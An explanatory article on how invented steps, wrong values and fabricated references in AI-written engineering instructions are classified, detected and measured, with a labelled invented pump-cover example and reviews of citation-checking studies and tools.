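# How invented steps, wrong values and false references in AI-written engineering instructions are detected and measured

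## What can be wrong in an AI-written instruction

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write maintenance procedures, assembly guides, inspection checklists and other technical instructions on request. Each of these texts is a procedure, meaning an ordered set of actions meant to reach a stated goal under stated conditions. Unlike a wrong sentence in an essay, a wrong step in a procedure can spoil every step after it, damage the machine or injure the person working on it. The possible errors range from a missing step to a citation of a standard that does not exist, and detecting different kinds of error requires different kinds of evidence.

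Nobody seems to have counted how often people ask chatbots for engineering instructions, such as those for pumps or switchgear. The nearest figure is that about 8.5% of ChatGPT messages seek how-to advice, which *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites as a reason for building a test of generated procedures. The figure comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and used a language model to sort the messages by topic. It covers how-to advice on every subject and leaves out business and enterprise accounts, which probably involve more maintenance work. Consumers sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 8.5% would be roughly 220 million how-to messages daily. When Chang and colleagues applied the same categories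 to two public collections of chatbot conversations, the how-to shares were 5.5% and 3.4%.

### How a model produces a procedure

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, its developers adjust it towards answers that people or grading programs score highly. A request for a pump procedure therefore yields text that resembles pump procedures, and no step in this process requires checking the pump's manual.

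In retrieval, a search program picks passages from a collection of documents, such as makers' manuals, and adds them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. The model can then base its answer on a source, and a checker can compare the two. But the search can return the manual for a different pump, or an old revision of the right one, and the model can still write things that the retrieved page does not contain. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study from the air-conditioning manufacturer Trane Technologies, stress that retrieval depends on a high-quality collection and judge an index impractical for narrow industrial fields, where the same word or acronym can have several meanings.

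Fluent writing and good formatting are poor evidence that an instruction is correct, with or without retrieval. Numbered steps, imperative verbs and figures with units appear in almost every procedure, and models learn them early. Chang and colleagues found that as the open Olmo models trained, formatting errors dropped quickly and then levelled off, while the procedures continued to become more correct. The finished Olmo 3 model, a small model with 7 billion parameters, produced the wrong number of steps in only 0.03% of cases. But about 70% of its procedures had a critical failure, meaning an error or omission serious enough to defeat the goal or make the instructions unusable.

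The weak spot is the specific fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as birthdays. If a model trains on N examples, and sr is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with at least 99% probability its error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday) and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the true frequencies. With a large N, many possible wrong answers and a well-calibrated model, the last three terms are small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning is that facts seen once indicate how many facts the data never showed at all.

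The torque for a pump cover is partly a fact of this kind. Bolt size narrows the range, but the exact figure depends on the maker's design, and for an obscure pump it may appear in one document or in none. The bound applies to models that have only been pre-trained. It does not make errors inevitable, because it would not apply to a system that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say such errors survive post-training because of the tests that developers optimise for. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. The guesses are also specific, such as a date instead of a season. In a procedure, that would mean giving an exact torque where the model should have written "see the manual".

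Freeman and colleagues point out that lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's outputs less random and more repeatable but cannot repair missing or outdated associations, so a wrong tolerance comes out the same each time. They also observe that invented content tends to follow the conventions of its field, so it looks credible to reviewers who have no independent source to check it against.

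### A constructed example: refitting a pump cover

The pump, manual, guide, tool and standard in the following example are all invented, and nobody should apply the figures to a real machine. The text on the left serves as the reference procedure, a trusted version that a checker compares with the generated one.

| Step | Maker's manual, section 6.2 | AI-written guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate the power. | Wipe the sealing faces with a lint-free cloth. |
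| 2 | Release the pressure in the connected pipes. | Isolate the power. |
| 3 | Clean the sealing faces. | Place the gasket. Section 6.4 of the manual permits reuse of an undamaged gasket. |
| 4 | Place the gasket and seat the cover. | Warm the cover to 60 °C with a hot-air gun. |
| 5 | Tighten the bolts crosswise in three passes to 120 N·m. | Seat the cover with a Corvane SG-4 alignment clamp. |
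| 6 | | Tighten the bolts crosswise in three passes to 120 lb·ft, as ISO 94417-2 requires. |

The invented manual does have a section 6.4. It lists the part numbers of spare gaskets and contains nothing about reuse.

The guide has seven errors, each of a different type.

| Error type | In the guide | What a checker needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted step: a required action is missing | No pressure release | The reference procedure, or enough experience to expect trapped pressure |
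| Invented step: an action with no basis in the source | Warming the cover | The reference procedure, and a judgement on whether the extra action does harm |
| Wrong order: an action comes before one it depends on | Hands on the sealing faces before the power is off | Knowledge of which steps depend on which |
| Wrong value: a figure or its unit is false | 120 lb·ft, about 163 N·m | The maker's figure and a unit conversion |
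| Nonexistent tool or part | The Corvane clamp | Catalogues or parts lists |
| Nonexistent reference | ISO 94417-2 | The publisher's index of standards |
| False attribution: a real source does not contain the claim | Gasket reuse in section 6.4 | The text of section 6.4 |

An existence check tests whether a cited document, standard or clause exists. A support check tests whether an existing source contains what the text attributes to it. The two need separate treatment because a source can exist without supporting the text, as with Section 6.4.

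Errors in the sequence of steps have been studied for longer than false references. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) sorts human mistakes in filmed tasks into deletion, insertion, substitution, transposition and wrong execution, which means doing the right step with the wrong details. These categories also apply to generated text because they describe differences between two lists of steps, whatever caused them. The paper's severity ranking applies less well, because it places a wrong object high and a wrong quantity low. That may suit making coffee, but on the pump cover a wrong quantity is dangerous. The guide's unit error loads the joint with 36% more torque than the maker specifies, and a search for the number 120 misses the error because the number itself matches.

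Instructions can also omit necessary detail or contradict themselves, though neither fault occurs in the pump guide. "Tighten the bolts firmly" leaves out the detail that would make the step workable. In a laboratory example from Chang and colleagues, the generated procedure ran a DNA-copying machine on "a program optimized for" the task, with no temperatures, times or cycle counts. Another of their examples contradicts itself by calling for cutting a board into five equal pieces and later putting the largest piece on top. A careful reader can catch a contradiction from the text alone, but the text does not show what has been left out.

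### Hallucination, error and harmless variation

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis in the source it should rest on. Six of the seven errors in the guide are hallucinations, if the order of the steps counts as a claim about sequence. The missing pressure release is not a hallucination, because it is an omission. It is no less dangerous and may be the worst error in the guide, but a count of hallucinations alone would miss it.

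"Error" is a broader term than "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as the plausible falsehoods among a model's errors, which excludes misspellings, for instance. The 2025 paper *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* similarly reserves the word for outputs that imply a false belief about the world they describe. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, use a broader definition that includes logical contradictions.

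*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, distinguishes failures of factuality, where a statement is false, from failures of faithfulness, where it has no basis in the source. An instruction can have one fault without the other. Suppose the pump's maker lowers the torque from 120 N·m to 110 N·m in a later bulletin. A guide that copies 120 N·m from the old manual is faithful to its source, but the value is now wrong. If the model had only the old manual in its prompt and wrote 110 N·m, the value would be correct but unfaithful, and the guide's author could not show where it came from.

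*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, and treats factual error separately. In one of its examples, a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date but not hallucinated, because it matches the training data. In another, a model reads a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. It answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. The distinction is useful to developers because the remedies differ. Declining to answer prevents invention without adding any knowledge, while supplying documents can bring stale knowledge up to date. A wider definition that includes factual error works better for checking instructions, because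 a wrong torque value causes a technician the same problem however it arose, and outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data.

The definition a tester picks affects the result. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that, for benchmarks in general, the choice of definition shapes what they measure. Comparing two error rates therefore requires knowing what served as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source took precedence in a conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* requires any definition to specify these three things. For the pump guide, the manual is the truth, and it takes precedence over workshop habit.

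Some departures from the manual are not mistakes. For example, the guide specifies a lint-free cloth where the manual has only "clean", and it splits the gasket and the cover into separate steps. Loginova and Keller count a deviation as a mistake if, left uncorrected, it would plausibly change the intended outcome, remove a precondition for a later step, or put the work into a wrong intermediate state. By this test, specifying the cloth is clearly not a mistake, but cleaning before isolating the power is, because the technician reaches into a machine that could start. Warming the cover is harder to judge from the text, because a warm cover shrinks as it cools and may reduce the load on the bolts by an amount that depends on the materials.

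### Measuring how well a checker works

A checker can be a person, a lookup program or another model. It can miss an error or flag something correct, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 steps contain errors, and a checker flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 correct steps. Its sensitivity, the share of real errors that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of correct items that it leaves unflagged, is 81 out of 90, or 90%. Although both rates are fairly high, 9 of its 17 flags are false alarms. It judges 89 steps correctly, whereas a checker that flagged nothing would judge 90 correctly with a sensitivity of zero.

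Computing sensitivity requires knowing which items are wrong, and one way to know is to plant the errors. *APTBench* (2025), a test for models that have only been pre-trained, uses a prompt that turns correct procedures into faulty ones by moving a step ahead of one it depends on, removing an essential step, or inserting a harmful one. Planting errors gives an exact count of what a checker should find, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unaided.

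The other way is to let people decide, and then it matters whether they agree. Inter-rater agreement measures how far independent reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers judge 10 procedures. Both call 2 faulty and 6 sound, and they split on the remaining 2. They agree 80% of the time, but some of that would happen by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

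Of the 20 verdicts, 6 are "faulty" and 14 are "sound". Two verdicts drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.44. The observed disagreement is 0.2, so alpha is about 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reviewers can have a high alpha and still be wrong. For example, two people who both read lb·ft as N·m agree with each other but miss the error.

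Getting annotators to agree on failures in real procedures takes work. In pilot rounds by Chang and colleagues, many annotators either treated every difference from the reference as critical or missed plain failures because the text read smoothly, and agreement (alpha) was 0.273. With better training material and three annotators who had passed a qualification test, alpha rose to 0.593 on whether a procedure contained any critical failure, but was only 0.307 on where the first failure occurred.

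## Checking whether a cited source exists

The pump guide cites ISO 94417-2, which does not exist. This is the easiest of the guide's seven errors to prove, because a checker with the right list to search needs no knowledge of pumps. Most research on existence checks concerns academic papers, and free databases list hundreds of millions of these. The methods need to be adapted for standards, manuals and part sheets.

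### From a citation to a verdict

An automated existence check usually has five steps: extraction, normalisation, search, scoring and a threshold.

Extraction means finding each citation in the text and splitting it into title, authors, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that publishers register for a document). Mistakes at this step can invalidate the later results. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no existing document. The program behind that figure had extracted citations from PDF files, where missing spaces joined DOIs to the words after them, and had counted fragments of tables as references. İlter then took the reference lists from the papers' source files, reviewed the doubtful entries by hand, and found that only 13 of 9,012 references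 (0.14%) were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations flagged by the first audit.

Before the search, normalisation removes differences that do not matter, such as capitals, punctuation and formatting commands. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a typical search sequence, used by a free web tool of the same name. The tool first queries Crossref, a large registry of DOIs, for the three closest records. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100 or differs in some detail, the tool also queries Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two broad indexes of research papers. It then compares the author lists from all three and adds 10 points if at least two authors appear in every list.

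Scoring measures how closely a record resembles the citation. CheckIfExist uses the edit distance, lev(a, b), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − lev(a, b) / length of the longer text

"Gasket" and "basket" differ in one of six letters, so they are 83% similar when compared letter by letter. Other tools compare whole words using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. This measure counts "gasket" and "gaskets" as completely different, just as it does "gasket" and "basket".

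İlter accepts a title if its similarity score is at least 85% and calls a score from 50% to 85% a partial match. Below 50%, the audit separates "not found", where every search ran and returned nothing similar, from "not checked", where a database did not respond or the entry had too little text to search. A tool that merges these two categories can report a source as fabricated because of a network fault.

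### An audit of ten models

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) applied these steps to 69,557 citations from ten models without web search. The citations covered 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. A typical prompt asked for the most important papers on a topic such as fatigue in welded steel connections. The instructions told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed, but also to list at least eight, which discourages a shorter list even when the model is confident of fewer.

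The program searched Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored each match from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

The title part of the score measures word overlap, and the author part compares surnames. Citations scoring 80 or more counted as "confirmed", and those scoring 65 to 79 counted as "probable". The headline hallucination rates include every citation that scored below 80, even the "probable" ones. These rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. By field, the rate was 50.1% for structural engineering, 41.8% for climate science, 39.4% for biomedicine and 26.6% for language processing and AI.

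Much of the one-in-two failure rate comes from the cut-off, so it does not prove that these models are useless for engineering references. Suppose a model cites "Fatigue life prediction of welded steel connections" and the real title is "Fatigue life prediction in welded steel bridge connections". The titles share 6 of 9 different words, which earns 40 points. The right author and year add 20 each, so the citation reaches 80 and counts as confirmed. If the model also gets the year wrong and earns nothing for it, the score drops to 60 and the real paper counts as hallucinated. The formula can also confirm a citation whose authors are all invented, because an exact title and the right year earn 80 points.

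Pooling Naser's counts for the ten models gives a rate of 41.7% at a cut-off of 80 and 17.4% at a cut-off of 65.

| Model | Share scoring below 80 | Share scoring below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The ranking changes as well. Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth place to second, and Kimi K2.5 replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 at the bottom.

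The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for 225 of the citations, 75 from each band. It classified as real all 75 confirmed citations, 71 of the 75 probable ones and 8 of the 75 that scored below 65. If those shares hold for all the citations in each band, about 17% of the citations were to nonexistent works, and roughly 60% of those in the headline count refer to real works, presumably with some details wrong. These are rough estimates because the sample is small and a language model did the checking.

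The gap between fields is harder to interpret because Naser gives no breakdown by field at the lower cut-off. Naser attributes it to training data, which contains many AI papers but few structural engineering papers, which are often behind paywalls. That is plausible, but there would also be a gap if the databases covered engineering papers less thoroughly.

Naser also reports a rate of 74.1% when prompts asked for recent papers and 55.0% when they asked for seminal ones. These cannot be the two parts of a set with a pooled rate of 41.7%, because an average cannot be lower than both of its parts. The paper's appendix suggests a possible explanation, which is that some prompts had the models choose five papers from a list Naser supplied, and such citations would nearly always be real. If the 69,557 citations include them, models citing from memory did worse than either pooled rate suggests.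 However, the test statistics for the comparison of recent and seminal papers imply a sample of about 69,400 citations, almost the whole set, which doesn't fit that explanation. All ten models did worse on recent papers, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

None of Naser's 3,030 control responses contained a citation, but the control prompt told the models not to cite anything. The result shows that the models followed that instruction, so it doesn't support Naser's further conclusion that models invent citations only when asked for them.

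### Filters that need no database

Invented references tend to vary from one attempt to the next, while well-known real papers recur. Naser tested two filters based on this. The first counted how many models gave the same title. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a database record, compared with 87.4% of those from two models and 95.6% of those from three or more. The second counted how often a model repeated a citation when given the same prompt three times. Of the citations it gave only once, 28.6% matched, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice.

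The filters take few resources to run, but these figures may overstate how well they work. If the calculation included the supplied lists, several models were choosing from the same real papers, which would produce some agreement by itself. The filters also discard real sources that only one model cites. In engineering those may be the ones that matter, since a service bulletin for an obscure pump is unlikely to appear in three models' answers.

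Naser also trained a classifier on 27 features taken only from a citation's text, such as the number of authors, the length of the journal's name and whether "et al." appears. Hallucinated citations listed fewer authors on average than verified ones (1.81 against 2.07) and contained "et al." less often (5% against 22%). The best version reached an AUC of 0.876, meaning that, given one random citation of each kind, it rates the hallucinated one as more suspicious 87.6% of the time. When Naser tested the classifier on citations from models not included in its training, the AUC averaged 0.834, with a low of 0.672.

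The classifier's main weakness is its labels. It was trained on the verdicts at the cut-off of 80, so by the estimate above, most of its "hallucinated" examples were real works cited with imperfect details. It may have learned to recognise sloppy citations more than invented ones. Its strongest signals would also be useless for standards, which engineers cite by number, without authors.

### Real papers with false details

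In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished nonexistent papers from real papers cited with wrong details. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. They then searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A match needed at least 90% similarity and had to pass a manual review. If no index had the title, they counted the response as fabricated.

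The share of responses with a fabricated reference, counting refusals in the total, ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%. The fabricated share was 55.4% across all models and 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026.

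These rates are not comparable with Naser's, because a model that lists papers on a broad topic can pick famous ones, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a single reference to fit a particular sentence. In 50 of the 69 passages, the printed reference was itself fabricated, so there was no original to recall.

Their most useful result for designing a checker is that, among references with a real title and a working identifier, 97.1% had the right journal but only 51.7% had a correct author list. Models typically named the first author correctly and made up the rest. A reader can still find such a paper, so this is a minor fault in a maintenance procedure.

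A more serious case is what İlter calls a chimeric reference, which combines plausible details, some of them from real publications, into a work that does not exist. Nine of the 13 fabrications in the re-audit were chimeric. Two carried the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so looking up the identifier seemed to confirm them. The automated pass classified eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine chimeras, since searching for an altered title often failed to find the real paper.

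### How well the tools perform

Author names were still the best single clue in the other test that measured them. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran their checker on 100 references known to be fabricated, taken from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". The fakes' average similarity scores, out of 100, were 62 for titles and 8 for authors. Yet the tool gives the title 60% of the weight and the authors 25%. When it cannot read any authors, it uses the title score in their place, which is how two of the six "verified" fakes got through.

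The tool's sensitivity was 94% when partial matches were counted as detections. The test contained no real references, so it did not measure how often the tool raises false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The fakes were also a convenience sample, which the company GPTZero had found with its own checker. Its technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the checker searches the web and academic databases and flags whatever it cannot fully match. Fakes that this kind of search misses would not have entered the set.

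Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, did include real references. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, found problems in 33 and ran five free tools on them. Their counts give these rates:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sensitivity | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 49% |
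| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 52% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 61% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 25% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 72% |

The two most sensitive tools flagged about half of the correct references. That might be tolerable for a procedure with six citations, where someone can look up each flagged one in a few minutes, but the error rate is too high for an automatic verdict. Badalova and Mayr attribute the false alarms partly to poor text extraction from PDFs and gaps in the databases. The test set is small, 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, and "problem" covers wrong venues and faulty DOIs as well as nonexistent works.

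A general chatbot with search can also check references in stages. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, first ask it to find each reference in an index, then to compare authors, year and venue, and finally to check selected claims against the source. They tested the first two stages on 100 citations from student dissertations, after planting 10 nonexistent references and 10 with corrupted details. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 10 nonexistent references. Gemini Flash 3.5 caught 9 and missed one whose title closely resembled a real one. Both chatbots' detection rates for planted fakes were at least as high as those of most of the dedicated tools in their own tests, but a perfect score on ten references is still compatible with a true sensitivity of about 70%. Ali and Elawady do not report the number of false alarms.

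### Links from systems with web search

Systems that search the web usually cite links, so checking whether a source exists means testing whether its link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten systems gave in answer to a set of 100 research questions. Between 5.4% and 18.5% were dead, depending on the system. They counted a dead link as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, held a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it held none. Hallucinated links made up 3.0% to 13.3% of all links.

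Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches to produce a long report, had the highest shares of both dead and hallucinated links. Four OpenAI search models produced no stale links. Every dead link they gave was missing from the archive, which suggests the models composed the addresses instead of copying them from search results. All ten systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In a larger test with 168,021 links, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were dead, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

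Link checks can flag real sources as fabricated and can also miss bad links. The archive has never covered the whole web, so *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats a dead link without an archived copy as only likely to be fabricated. Some publishers' sites return the code for "OK" with a page that reads "not found". *ScholarEval* (2025), a system for assessing research ideas, undercounted bad links for this reason, as its developers found by manual inspection. Manufacturers' support sites often require a login, which would cause both problems because the archive cannot copy the manuals and the checker may reach only the login page.

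Giving a model a link checker removes most dead links. When Rao and colleagues let models test their own links and replace the bad ones, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks against automated visitors.

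Another remedy is to keep the model from writing the reference itself. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers and asked for full references. With web search alone, 28.2% were perfect. When the model could search DBLP, a computer science index, but still wrote the entry itself, 47.1% were perfect. When a program copied the entry directly from the index, 82.7% were perfect and no entry contained a corrupted detail. In 15.7% of cases the model still picked the wrong paper, so the program copied an accurate reference to that paper.

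### Standards, manuals and part sheets

A failed search shows that a source doesn't exist only if the index would have listed it. Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar index scholarly works and some standards, but they usually don't list pump manufacturers' manuals or seal data sheets, so a tool built on them would flag both as suspicious. İlter set aside web pages, software and similar material for this reason.

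A checker should look up a cited standard in the catalogue of the body that issues it, such as ISO, IEEE or ASTM. The catalogue should contain every standard the body has published, so a missing number is strong evidence that the reference was invented. The match has to be exact, because similarity scores are misleading for numbers. After normalisation, ISO 94417-2 and ISO 94417-3 differ in one character out of nine, which makes them 89% similar, enough to pass İlter's threshold for titles. A checker should therefore compare the issuing body, number, part and year separately. It also has to recognise national adoptions, such as BS EN ISO 12100, which is the British edition of ISO 12100.

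A yes or no is too crude an answer here, because standards go through editions and some are withdrawn.

| What the catalogue shows | Verdict on the reference |
|---|---|
| No such number | Nonexistent, unless it is a typing error or belongs to another body |
| The number, but not the cited year | Real standard, nonexistent edition |
| The cited edition and a newer one | Real but superseded |
| The cited edition, withdrawn without replacement | Real but no longer in force |
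| The cited edition, current | Exists |

A checker can confirm that a cited standard exists but miss that it is out of date. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding program, records an August 2026 check of its own references against issuing bodies. The check confirmed IEEE 1012-2016 and its DOI but missed that a 2024 edition had already replaced it. A further check in November found the error. A contract or regulation may require an older edition, so someone has to know which edition applies to the machine before treating the citation as a mistake.

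References to parts of a document need a separate check. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Expert users rarely noticed false citation details. A program can catch these errors by comparing the cited clause, page or table with the document's table of contents, which many standards bodies offer as a free preview.

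No single catalogue covers manuals and part sheets, so the checker has to search the manufacturer's site by model, document number and revision. If the search fails, the checker has to ask the manufacturer and should record the source as "not checked" until it replies.

No published test seems to measure how often models invent the numbers of standards, or how well any checker catches them. The closest studies each miss part of the problem:

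- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards, some of them in the lists of referenced documents. The best model scored 0.328 on a scale where experts scored 0.664. The score also covers structure, scope and terminology, so it says little about references alone.
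- Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, had architects and fire engineers grade answers about Hong Kong's fire code. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause earned 80%, and one with fabricated content earned 30%. The models averaged about 57 to 65, but an average like that does not reveal how many clauses they invented.
- *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tests models on codes from a closed medical catalogue, which is the nearest parallel to a standards number. Without retrieval, 18% to 54% of the codes were impossible under the catalogue's own format rules, nearly always because the final check digit was wrong. Standards numbers have no check digit, so an invented one looks as valid as a real one until someone searches the catalogue.

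Since nobody knows how often models invent standards, the safe course is to look up every one cited. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis system whose prompt tells the model not to invent standards and to attach a "verify reference" tag to each one it cites. The instruction not to invent standards may not work, but the tags give a reviewer a complete list to look up.

Looking up a standard's number is not enough, because a real standard may not cover what it is cited for. In NIA's *Bad Specs*, an insulation trade association's warning about AI-written specifications, a chatbot specifies a vapour retarder for chilled-water pipes "per ASTM C921". C921 exists, but it covers jacketing materials and sets no performance criteria for vapour retarders on elastomeric foam. NIA advises confirming the edition and scope as well as the number. The catalogue entry often gives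 the scope, but comparing the full text may require a person, because ASTM International prohibits entering its standards into AI tools. The pump guide's other reference has the same weakness. Section 6.4 of the manual exists, so the claim that it permits reusing a gasket passes every check described so far.

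## Checking whether a real source says what is claimed

A checker has to open the manual and read section 6.4 to catch the pump guide's false claim about gasket reuse. Support checks like this one matter more as models invent fewer sources. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, models cited statutes from memory and a program looked up the section numbers they gave. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, though the much smaller Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of those it cited.

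### The steps of a support check

A checker first decides which statements a citation covers. The program in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Under the annotation guide in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators also look for citations in earlier paragraphs and in a list of sources at the end. A citation's scope can be unclear even within a single sentence. When the pump guide gives a crosswise pattern, three passes and a torque "as ISO 94417-2 requires", the reference could cover all three details or only the last.

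The checker then splits the claim into parts. Under a judging prompt in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a claim scores 2 if the source directly supports every factual part, including important qualifiers, and contradicts none. It scores 1 if the source supports at least one part and 0 if the source supports none. The guide's gasket claim has two parts: that section 6.4 permits reuse and that the gasket must be undamaged. A list of part numbers supports neither, so the claim scores 0.

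The next step is to find the relevant passage. By default, *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, gives the whole source to a language model, which finds and judges the passages in one step. It can also split the source into overlapping windows of three sentences and rank them by shared keywords and similar meaning. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that reading only the start of a long document makes the share of unsupported citations look several times larger than it is.

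RefVerifier then returns one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported (the source refutes the claim) or not enough information. The last two need to be separate because they require different repairs. If section 6.4 prohibited reuse, the step would have to be removed. Section 6.4 doesn't address reuse, so the permission might still appear elsewhere in the manual.

These verdicts show only whether the source supports the claim. Under the annotation guide for *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers, annotators mark even a true claim as unsupported if the cited excerpt does not back it.

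### Why similar wording is weak evidence

Some systems replace the verdict with a measure of similarity. Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, describe a program in which several AI agents negotiate the requirements for a system, such as the sensors of a self-driving car. To find hallucinated requirements, it converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then compares that list, a, with the list b for each passage in a collection that includes standards such as ISO 26262 on vehicle safety:

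cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the closest passage scores below 0.60, the program flags the requirement so that a person can review it.

A low similarity score is a good reason for suspicion because it suggests that nothing in the collection covers the subject, but a high score shows only that some passage does. "Reuse the gasket if it is undamaged" and "Do not reuse the gasket, even if it is undamaged" share their subject and most of their words, so a similarity filter would probably accept one as support for the other.

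In ArgRE's second check, a language model decides whether at least one requirement satisfies each applicable clause of a standard. ArgRE's requirements covered 84.7% of these clauses, against about 48% for rival systems. This check can detect a missing requirement but not an invented one, because adding a baseless requirement leaves the coverage unchanged. ArgRE therefore relies on the 0.60 filter to catch invented requirements.

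Tests of similarity measures support this concern. Goo and colleagues found that passages supporting scientific claims and passages refuting them shared about the same amount of vocabulary with the claims, with a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.06. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) used embeddings to detect 94% of artificially made hallucinations with no false alarms. But on three collections of real model output, the same approach wrongly flagged 100%, 88% and 50% of the sound answers.

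### How reliable the checkers are

Two kinds of program judge support directly. An entailment classifier is a fairly small model trained to predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model judge is a general language model that receives the claim, the source and instructions for grading. Goo and colleagues tested both kinds on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled:

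| Checker | Unsupported claims flagged (sensitivity) | Supported claims left unflagged (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 54% | 90% |
| The judge built into OpenScholar, a literature-search system | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 92% | 46% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for testing retrieval systems | 96% | 30% |
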